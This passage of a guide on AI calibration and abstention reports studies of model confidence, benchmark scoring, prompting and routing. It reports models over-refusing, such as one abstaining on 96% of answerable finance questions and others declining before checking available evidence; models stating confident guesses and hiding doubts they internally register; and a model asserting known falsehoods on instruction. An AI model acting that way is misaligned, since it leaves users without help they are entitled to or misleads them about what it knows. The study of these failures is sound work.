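Suppose two other assistants also get six of the ten questions right. One gives 60% confidence for every answer. The other gives 95% for its right answers and 85% for its wrong ones. AUC again measures ranking, in this case how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

| Assistant | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
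|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 15 points | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always says 60% | 0 points | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Says 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 37 points | 0.291 | 1.00 |

The assistant that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator decide which answers to check. The one that says 95% or 85% is badly overconfident, yet an operator who sends every answer with confidence below 90% to a reviewer will catch all four errors. This assistant has the worst Brier score because the penalty for its inflated confidence outweighs the benefit of perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator therefore needs both a calibration measure and a ranking measure.

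Inflated confidence scores are easier to correct than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If past answers given at 85% confidence were right less often than that, the product can display a lower number for new answers at 85%. This doesn't help when an assistant gives every answer 60%, because changing the number wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

Some current models may have the harder problem of stating confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether stated confidence helped to identify correct answers within each of six frontier models. For five of them, it either didn't help or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer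 was right. This was a case study of one unusual task, judging an author's age, and confidence may be more informative on other tasks. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones on a product's own questions before using confidence to make decisions.

### Why models guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer, and that a model has probability p of being right. Its expected score if it answers is

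p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p(1 + k) is greater than k, which means

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If a model has a 30% chance of being right about Norwick, guessing scores 0.3 points on average when the penalty k for a wrong answer is 0, and −1.8 when k is 3. With no penalty, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and any chance of being right makes its average score higher.

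Most benchmarks penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. In OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Companies that choose and tune models by these rankings will tend to produce models that guess.

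The paper also estimates how often models will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has had only its initial training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, and adding it to mainstream tests instead of creating more specialised ones. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t ÷ (1 − t). (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) When the penalty is unstated, the test favours models that happen to be about as cautious as its designers. Stating it lets the same model answer freely at a 50% threshold and hold back at 90%. A tester can check this by running the same questions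 at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the model should abstain more often and be right more often when it does answer.

The derivation shows what a score-maximising model would do, but not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, seems to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training. Calibration error, measured from token probabilities, rose by an average of 15.8 points when they used the post-trained models in chat format. Benchmark scores are one possible cause. Michael and colleagues suggest another, that people rating replies during training may prefer confident ones.

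A stated threshold also works only if the model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Otherwise, "answer only above 75%" will remove both alike. Users don't state penalties either, and a model that abstains when told that a wrong answer loses three points may still guess when a student asks what year something happened. An operator should therefore also test questions with no scoring rule attached.

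The paper accepts that real errors vary in seriousness and that a reply can hedge or omit a doubtful detail instead of saying "I don't know". It argues that an explicit confidence threshold is useful even if somewhat arbitrary. That seems right for comparing models. For a particular product, the threshold should depend on how much harm its errors do. If a wrong date does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

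Setting the penalty to zero can be legitimate. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* is meant to measure what models know, so it is described to them as "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong. This follows the advice to state the rule, but the resulting score doesn't show whether a model abstains when it should.

### One score for every threshold

An operator may not know which threshold to choose, or may serve users who need different ones. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the system's points over every threshold from 0 to 1. At each threshold t, the system answers if its stated confidence is at least t and abstains otherwise. The points are the same as in the derivation above, with a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a wrong answer.

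A right answer with stated confidence s earns 1 point at every threshold up to s, which averages to s. A wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) at each of those thresholds, and calculus gives the total:

- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm

The best possible average score is 1, a model that always abstains scores 0, and there is no lower limit. A model's expected score is highest when it states its true probability of being right.

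In the ten invented answers, the six right answers contribute 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.8 in total. The wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.9 + ln(0.1) = −1.40, and the three wrong answers at 60% contribute −0.32 each. The average over all ten is about 0.24.

If the assistant had instead stated 99.9% for the wrong answer it gave at 90%, the calibration error would rise only from 15 to 16 points and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.244, but BAS would fall to −0.21, which is worse than not answering. This makes BAS good at exposing errors stated as near certainties, but also unstable, because a single such error can dominate the score, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* points out. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would make the score minus infinity, so the tester has to cap confidence below 100%, and the choice of cap can change the result. The formula also weights every threshold equally, but Wu and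 colleagues describe a version that lets an operator give more weight to the thresholds that matter for the product.

Researchers tested 12 models, most of them now old. On medical multiple-choice questions, all 12 had a BAS above zero. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, all 12 scored below zero, so by this measure their confidence was worse than useless. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1 and 68.8 points), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26 respectively. Llama had stated more of its wrong answers with near certainty.

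Changing the prompt improved Llama's score from −2.97 to −0.25, with almost no change in accuracy. The new prompt asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers took the most probable. An operator can do this in one request, whereas asking the model to reflect on its answer takes a second request and had mixed effects on BAS.

Wu and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence scores, using questions with known answers to learn how often answers at each stated confidence were correct. Llama's calibration error fell from 68.1 to 1.5 points, and its BAS rose to 0.024. But Llama got only 19.4% of these questions right, and assigning 19.4% confidence to every answer would give a BAS of about 0.020. After recalibration, Llama's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but was barely better than a constant at separating right answers from wrong ones.

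### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before running their study, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results afterwards. The 11 models they tested, released in 2024 and 2025, averaged 88% stated confidence but 79% accuracy.

The nine-point gap combines overconfidence and underconfidence. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all except the smallest Llama model were underconfident.

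Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built one that changes only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. Models' average confidence that they were within one year was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Their average confidence that they were within 20 years was 80.5%, below the true probability of 92.0%.

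People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard–easy effect. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it won't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones, so the effect needs no special explanation such as vanity.

A test that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore make an assistant look well calibrated. If half the questions were the one-year kind and half the 20-year kind, average confidence would exceed accuracy by less than seven points, although the assistant was overconfident by almost 25 points on the hard half. An operator should report calibration separately for each level of difficulty, and particularly for rare or recent facts.

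Reasoning models did much better than chat models on the life-expectancy test. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. But in this test you can tell from the question how hard the task is, since guessing within one year is clearly harder than guessing within 20. Nothing in a question like "What year did the Norwick schools switch?" shows that the answer is obscure.

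### The model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

| How they measured confidence | Average rise when the answer appeared to be the model's own |
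|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points |
| Phrase from a list | 26.8 points |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% is the average for the least favourable method. Individual results ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model using percentages to 46.1 points for a Qwen model using phrases.

After the assistant answers, the tester can start a new request, present the answer as the user's, and ask the assistant how confident it is that the answer is correct. On average, this lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method, without retraining.

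The study probably overstates the benefit of the remedy. The researchers asked about all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence would improve calibration. The same change could make an assistant underconfident if it is right 90% of the time. The six models were also fairly small, with public weights, and larger commercial models may behave differently. An operator can check whether the remedy helps by comparing the assistant with and without it on a few hundred answers.

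The effect also matters for LLM graders. Asking a model "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is likely to produce higher confidence than showing the answer to a fresh copy of the model.

### Questions that have no answer

For some questions, the right response is not to give a definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, covering six situations:

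- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false assumption.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- An essential detail is missing, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- It is unclear what the user wants.

The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question. They then measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. An assistant that always says "I don't know" would score 100% on recall, so the collection also contains answerable questions, which let a tester measure precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

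Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on answerable questions but made them abstain even less. Some models expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

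The 24% comes from comparing only two reasoning models, both now old, with the models they were developed from. But it is consistent with *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which found internal signs that reasoning models recognise an unsolvable problem, although they often fail to say so. If that holds for newer models, they make some of their guesses without reporting a doubt, and a prompt might correct that more easily than a lack of knowledge.

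Abstention rates are hard to compare when tests define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply with caveats as an abstention, so "probably 2014, but please check" could count. A test that checks for the right date would mark the same reply wrong if the year was not 2014. *AbstentionBench* also used a small language model to judge abstentions, and its judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time.

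### Right, wrong and abstained

The clearest way to report a factual test is to give three shares that add up to 100%. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers | Wrong when it isn't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% | 88% |
| Cautious | 52% | 8% | 40% | 87% | 17% |

The bold model scores eight points higher on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the cautious model scores higher, by 44 points to 25. The cautious model stays ahead whenever the penalty is more than about 0.3, so the bold model is the better choice only where errors do very little harm.

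The last column is what the testing company Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that this means the model nearly always gave an answer when it didn't have the right one, not that 91% of its answers were false. A model that got 90% of questions right, got 9% wrong and abstained on 1% would have a rate of 90%, because it gave a wrong answer to 9 of every 10 questions it didn't get right. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest accuracy of any model in the test at the time, according to Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest*.

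Claude Fable 5 shows the same split. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model ranked first for accuracy on the same company's test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. It still ranked first on the combined index, so an operator who read only the index wouldn't see the 15th-place result.

Readers can sometimes work out the shares of right, wrong and declined answers from what a company or tester publishes. On a test of facts recalled from memory, GPT-5 answered 55.8% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. It therefore got about 31% wrong, and was right about 64% of the time when it answered.

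Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining 27.9% was wrong answers and how much was abstentions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), who built the test, reported an F1 score of 55.6, a kind of average of overall accuracy and accuracy when the model answers. If both figures describe the same run, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 54.5% of the time, wrong about 41.5% and abstained about 4%. Assessing Gemini 4's overconfidence would require all three shares, either from published results or from running the test.

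An upgrade can make an assistant more likely to attempt an answer. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were wrong more often than right. The change might still benefit a product in which errors do little harm, but it would probably make one that gives medical or legal information worse.

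The card also says that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it complied more often than recent Claude models with system prompts asking it to assert things it knew to be false. A test would count such a reply as a confident error, although the model's estimate of the facts may have been sound. Testers should therefore run the questions with and without the product's system prompt before attributing these errors to poor calibration. They should also repeat the test on each new version, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after only two months.

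## Prompting the assistant to decline, ask or express doubt

The student who asked about the Norwick schools would have been better off being told "I don't know" than "2014". An operator can make such replies more likely by changing the system prompt, without retraining the model. But each of the usual instructions leaves something unspecified.

| Instruction | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
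| Permission to abstain | "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'." | How sure is sure enough |
| A stated penalty | "A wrong answer loses three points. 'I don't know' loses none." | Whether the model can estimate its chance of being right |
| A request for confidence | "Give your answer and the probability that it is right." | What should happen when the number is low |
| A request to list gaps | "Before answering, list anything you need and don't have." | Whether the listed gaps are real |
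| An order to ask | "If the request is ambiguous, ask what the user means." | Which ambiguities are worth a question |

### When a cautious prompt pays

A cautious prompt removes right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong. With a cautious prompt, it declines 21 of the 100: 12 it would have got wrong and 9 it would have got right. That leaves 71 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer subtracts a penalty.

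| Penalty for a wrong answer | Original prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 71 − 4 = 67 |
| 3 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 71 − 24 = 47 |

The prompt loses 9 right answers, worth one point each, and removes 12 errors, so it raises the score when the penalty per error is above 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. For any prompt, the break-even penalty is the number of right answers lost divided by the number of errors removed.

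Declining also inconveniences users if they have to look elsewhere. Deducting 0.2 points for each declined question subtracts 4.2 points for the 21 refusals and raises the break-even penalty to 13.2 ÷ 12 = 1.1.

If the assistant declined 21 questions at random, it would remove about 4 errors and 17 right answers, and the prompt would help only if the penalty were above 4. An operator therefore has to know which answers the prompt removed. To find out, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ask for a best guess after every "I don't know" and grade it. In the example, the prompt catches 12 of 20 errors (60%) and keeps 71 of 80 right answers (89%). Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a targeting score of 0.49, where random refusals would score 0 and refusing all the errors and nothing else would score 1.

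### Permission to say "I don't know"

The same permission affects models very differently. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then asked them questions from PopQA, a test with many little-known facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

Some of the newest models abstain far too much. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026. When it had to choose one of four options, it got 53.8% right. When it could also choose "I don't know", it abstained 96.4% of the time. It got 98.4% of its remaining answers right, but right answers made up only 3.5% of all its responses. Blind guessing would get 25% right, so even if it guessed blindly on every question it couldn't answer, it must have been able to answer about 38% of the questions,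 and it abstained on most of those too. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, forcing it to answer would give a higher score unless each error loses more than about 1.1 points.

A high abstention rate also doesn't show that a model has noticed a problem with the question. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the right answer was there and on 74.1% when it wasn't, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 0.2% to 2.1%. The small average rise may be partly reasonable, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that it is missing. Language models also wrote and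 checked the questions without expert review, so a few abstentions may have been due to faulty questions.

Based on the published rates, when the right option was present, Astra gave about 34 right and 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. Sol is the better choice if errors do little harm. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question earns none, Astra scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.6 points.

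Models with tools can decline to answer before examining the evidence available to them. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of the runs that asked it to recognise something. When it and two related models declined, they had usually made only two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image, compared with five to ten calls in the runs they answered. Astra declined 25 questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. A product with search should therefore let the model say "I don't know" only after it has searched.

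### Stating a penalty

In theory, a stated penalty shows the model how confident it should be before answering. Large models respond, but too little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining on short factual questions. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but at 75% and 90% credit, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

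Other tests found that changing the stated penalty or threshold had almost no effect on abstention. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), abstention did not change significantly when the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point.

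Small changes in wording mattered much more. In Moon's test, a line asking for brevity lowered abstention from 20% to 9%. Moon also trained one model to abstain at stated thresholds. At a 75% threshold, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. Many system prompts ask for short replies, so an operator should retest abstention after changing any line about length or style.

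Rewarding "I don't know" seems to work better than penalising errors. Zong and colleagues offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Raising the penalty to 100 left the share of errors caught almost the same (48.1% before, 47.4% after). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased that share to 77.6%, but reduced the share of right answers kept from 90.0% to 67.7%. Even then the model wasn't maximising its score, since the best policy is never to answer when abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1.

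### Combining confidence, payoffs and principles

The I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, states the payoffs (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining), and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering is better than declining when confidence is above 70%.

Zong and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each adds. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA:

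| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

The payoffs and the principles make the model more cautious, and the request for confidence keeps it from refusing nearly everything. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles produced the largest gain of any step, even though they look like text that would have no effect. Compared with versions that had fewer parts, the full prompt had the best targeting score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test.

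I-CALM compares less favourably with simpler methods. The next table converts the published rates for GPT-5 mini into results per 100 questions. The cut-off method shows as many answers as I-CALM does, but only those with the highest stated confidence.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | −6 | −110 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 23 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
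| Confidence cut-off | 38 | 18 | 20 | −17 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 16 | −24 |

At a penalty of 1, I-CALM scores the same as the plain instruction and lower than the cut-off. At a penalty of 3, only the plain instruction scores higher than never answering. PopQA is hard for this model, and a different cut-off or payoffs would change the result. Still, the table is a good reason to try the plain instruction before the elaborate one.

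The paper's headline result is a targeting score 28.7% better than the confidence cut-off's. This is the average of three changes: −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama 3 8B, a small, old model. All the tests used short questions with one checkable answer, so they don't show how I-CALM affects a long reply with dozens of claims.

An operator can also have software apply the cut-off, which makes the threshold easy to change. The confidence should come from a new request that presents the answer as the user's, since this reduced overconfidence in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Moon's software cut-off, which was corrected using questions with known answers, became stricter as the threshold rose. It let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 71% to 89%. But when Moon derived the correction from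 one set of questions and applied it to a more obscure set, the results at 75% were worse than never answering. The correction therefore has to come from questions like those the product's users ask.

### When none of the options is right

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and removed the correct option from half of them. They told five models to pick the best option or abstain if none was appropriate. On the altered questions, the models still picked an option 55% to 81% of the time.

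A safety prompt then told them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average fell from about 70% to 48%, and a second set of questions from African medical schools gave almost the same averages. On the US questions, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 81% to 65% and Grok 3 from 75% to 29%. But Grok 3 also lost accuracy on the unaltered questions, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point.

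For those four, the prompt removed about 18 wrong choices per 100 altered questions and cost one right answer per 100 unaltered ones. That is an excellent trade when half the questions have no right option. If only 2 in 100 did, the prompt would remove about 0.35 errors and cost about one right answer, and would pay only above a penalty of nearly 3. (This leaves out any errors it prevents on ordinary questions.)

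The prompt for open questions had a smaller effect. It asked models to recommend urgent care where needed and to express uncertainty when they lacked information. On 861 health conversations, it reduced premature answers by only 4 to 8 points. Models answered too soon most often when a patient left out important details but mentioned nothing alarming. Without the prompt, they did so in 73% to 96% of these cases, compared with 5% to 36% of cases that might be urgent. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, although a second judge mostly agreed. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates are less useful than the finding that models still make many errors when given a general call for caution.

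A more specific instruction can do better. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the right option from maths questions and compared three instructions. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on questions they had always got right when the answer was present.

| Instruction | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the penalty only | 23.5% | 41.1% | 31.2% |
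| Also says to abstain if unsure | 21.5% | 48.2% | 32.5% |
| Also says to abstain if no option is valid | 12.8% | 27.6% | 9.1% |

Telling the models to abstain if unsure hardly helped, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Naming the actual problem, a missing right option, cut the errors by a third to more than two-thirds. Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 made almost no difference. With the most specific instruction, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Every altered question lacked a right option, so these figures don't show how many correct answers the instruction would prevent on questions that have one.

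For a product with search, the equivalent instruction would be "If none of the retrieved pages gives the year, say so." This is probably better than "Be careful not to guess", but an operator should test it on questions whose answers the search does find.

### Listing what is missing and asking the user

A request can be impossible to answer well because the user left something out. The student's question about Norwick could mean the year the schools decided to switch or the year classes first started later. Models seldom ask the user to clarify. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but no model sought clarification on more than 5% of them when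 asked the questions normally.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. That recognition is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and 51.8% of the clear ones. If 20 of a product's 100 requests were ambiguous, a prompt that made GPT-4.1 ask for clarification whenever it flagged a request would produce about 15 useful questions and 41 needless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones (4.9%).

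Adding retrieved passages made models even less likely to ask for clarification. Haiku asked on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them. A passage about one film version of Annie makes a question about the film look answerable without showing which version the user meant, so adding search to a product doesn't remove the need for clarification.

Later work finds that models ask too few questions in other settings too. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than an ambiguous programming task needed, and more thinking didn't make them ask more. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that ten models asked too few questions on its benchmark, and that the problem worsened as the conversation went on.

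Telling a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask too often. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. The researchers instead trained models with one reward for asking at the right time and another for questions whose answers helped.

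Asking for a list of gaps before the answer gives the user more control. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson on prompting, suggests using two separate messages. The first asks only what is missing and which assumptions in the question the model can't confirm. Once the user has replied to the list, the second asks for the answer, with a mark on every part that depends on a listed gap. The lesson gives no test of this prompt, but it describes a pilot study by Wagner in which a small Llama model was told to check a question's assumptions. The model challenged 74% of questions with a false assumption, but also 57% of the sound ones. Some of the listed gaps will be imaginary, so the user should treat the list as things to check.

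Prompts that encourage abstention can also lead an assistant to answer "unknown" when the correct answer is "no". A study missing from a teacher's list of approved sources is not approved if the list is complete, but its status is unknown if the list is only a selection. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found that an abstention prompt reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased unjustified "unknown" ones.

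Instead of asking a clarifying question, the assistant can often answer and state its assumption, as in "The first year classes started later was 2016, if that is what you mean by the switch." The user gets an answer at once and can correct the assumption. Asking is worth the delay when the possible meanings lead to very different work, or when the assistant is about to do something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

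### Why hedging everything gives no information

An operator may have the assistant add "Please verify this information" to every reply. The warning appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help the user choose which ones to check.

Suppose instead that the assistant hedges 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones:

| Reply | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 25 | 15 (60%) |
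| Not hedged | 75 | 5 (7%) |

The user would find 15 of the 20 errors by checking the 25 hedged answers, but only about five by checking 25 answers at random. Hedging only some answers isn't enough to help her find errors. If the assistant hedged 15 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones, 20% of the hedged answers would be wrong, the same share as among all the answers.

An operator can test whether hedged replies are wrong more often than unhedged ones by having people or a grader mark which replies contain a hedge, then comparing the error rates. A prompt can also ask the assistant to express doubt about particular claims. A reply such as "I found the study, but I couldn't confirm the year" is more useful to a student than "I may make mistakes" because it identifies what she needs to check.

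## Routing questions to another model, to search or to a person

If the assistant's model never learned when the Norwick schools switched, prompting can at best get it to say "I don't know". Routing can get the student the year by changing who or what answers her and what information they have. For each request, the product makes four decisions, each of which can go wrong in two directions.

| Decision | Useful signals | Failure it can reduce | What the user sees if it is wrong |
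|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | A hard request, or low confidence in a cheap model's answer | Wrong answers that a stronger model would get right | A shallow answer to a hard question, or a slow answer to an easy one |
| How much effort | Several steps, or requirements that affect each other | Skipped steps and overlooked requirements | A plausible plan that breaks one condition, or a long wait for a simple fact |
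| Whether to search | A rare, recent or changing fact, or a request for a source | Invented references and outdated facts | Last year's price given as today's, or irrelevant web results |
| Whether to bring in a person | High stakes, repeated failure, or a request for a person | Costly errors that no model reliably avoids | The same useless reply again and again, or a queue for something the assistant could have answered |

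A stronger model or more reasoning is unlikely to help with the Norwick date. The student needs a search or someone at the school office.

### A cheap model backed by a strong one

A product can choose a model before any model has answered, using only the conversation so far. It can also use a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and the product passes the question to a stronger model if the answer looks doubtful. A cascade can use the cheap model's confidence to decide when to escalate, but the operator pays for two answers to every escalated question and the user waits for both.

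Suppose a cheap model answers 10,000 questions and gets 600 wrong. A router uses a confidence signal to send 2,000 of the questions to a strong model, including 420 that the cheap model got wrong. The strong model gets 100 of the 2,000 wrong. The cheap model's other 8,000 answers contain 180 errors, so the total falls from 600 to 280.

The table adds invented prices of 0.1 cents for an answer from the cheap model and 1 cent for an answer from the strong model. Its figures are also based on the assumption that the strong model would get 180 questions wrong if it answered all 10,000.

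| Arrangement | Errors left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model throughout | 600 | $10 |
| Good signal escalates 2,000 | 280 | $30 |
| Uninformative signal escalates 2,000 | 516 | $30 |
| Strong model throughout | 180 | $100 |

With the good signal, the cascade removes 320 errors for an extra $20, or about 6 cents each. Using the strong model for every question would remove another 100 errors for a further $70, or 70 cents each. The further $70 is worth paying if a typical error does more than 70 cents of harm, which is likely in a product that drafts contracts but not in one that answers film trivia.

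If the signal is uninformative, the 2,000 escalated questions are a random sample and include only a fifth of the cheap model's errors, or 120. The strong model gets 36 of the 2,000 wrong, leaving 600 − 120 + 36 = 516 errors in total. The cascade now costs 24 cents per error removed, slightly more than the 21 cents per error for switching every question to the strong model, so it is no longer cost-effective.

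A good signal isn't enough if both models lack the same facts. If the strong model got 400 of the 2,000 escalated questions wrong instead of 100, 580 errors would remain. GPT-5's results on SimpleQA, the test of short facts, show a milder version of this problem. OpenAI tested the models without web access:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% |
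| GPT-5's thinking model | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Smaller version of the thinking model | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Moving every question from the fast model to the thinking model would reduce wrong answers only from 47% to 40%. The smaller model, which took over when users reached their limit, had far less knowledge but also guessed less. To users moved to it, the assistant could seem to have suddenly started saying "I don't know".

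An operator can test a routing signal before building anything. The cheap and strong models answer the same few hundred questions from the product's logs, and reviewers grade the answers. Among the questions the cheap model got wrong, the operator then counts how many the signal would have escalated and how many the strong model got right.

### What became of the GPT-5 router

GPT-5 made the idea of using several models together visible to hundreds of millions of people, but the idea is older. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that it dates from around 2018 and that outsiders can't know whether GPT-4 already used a router.

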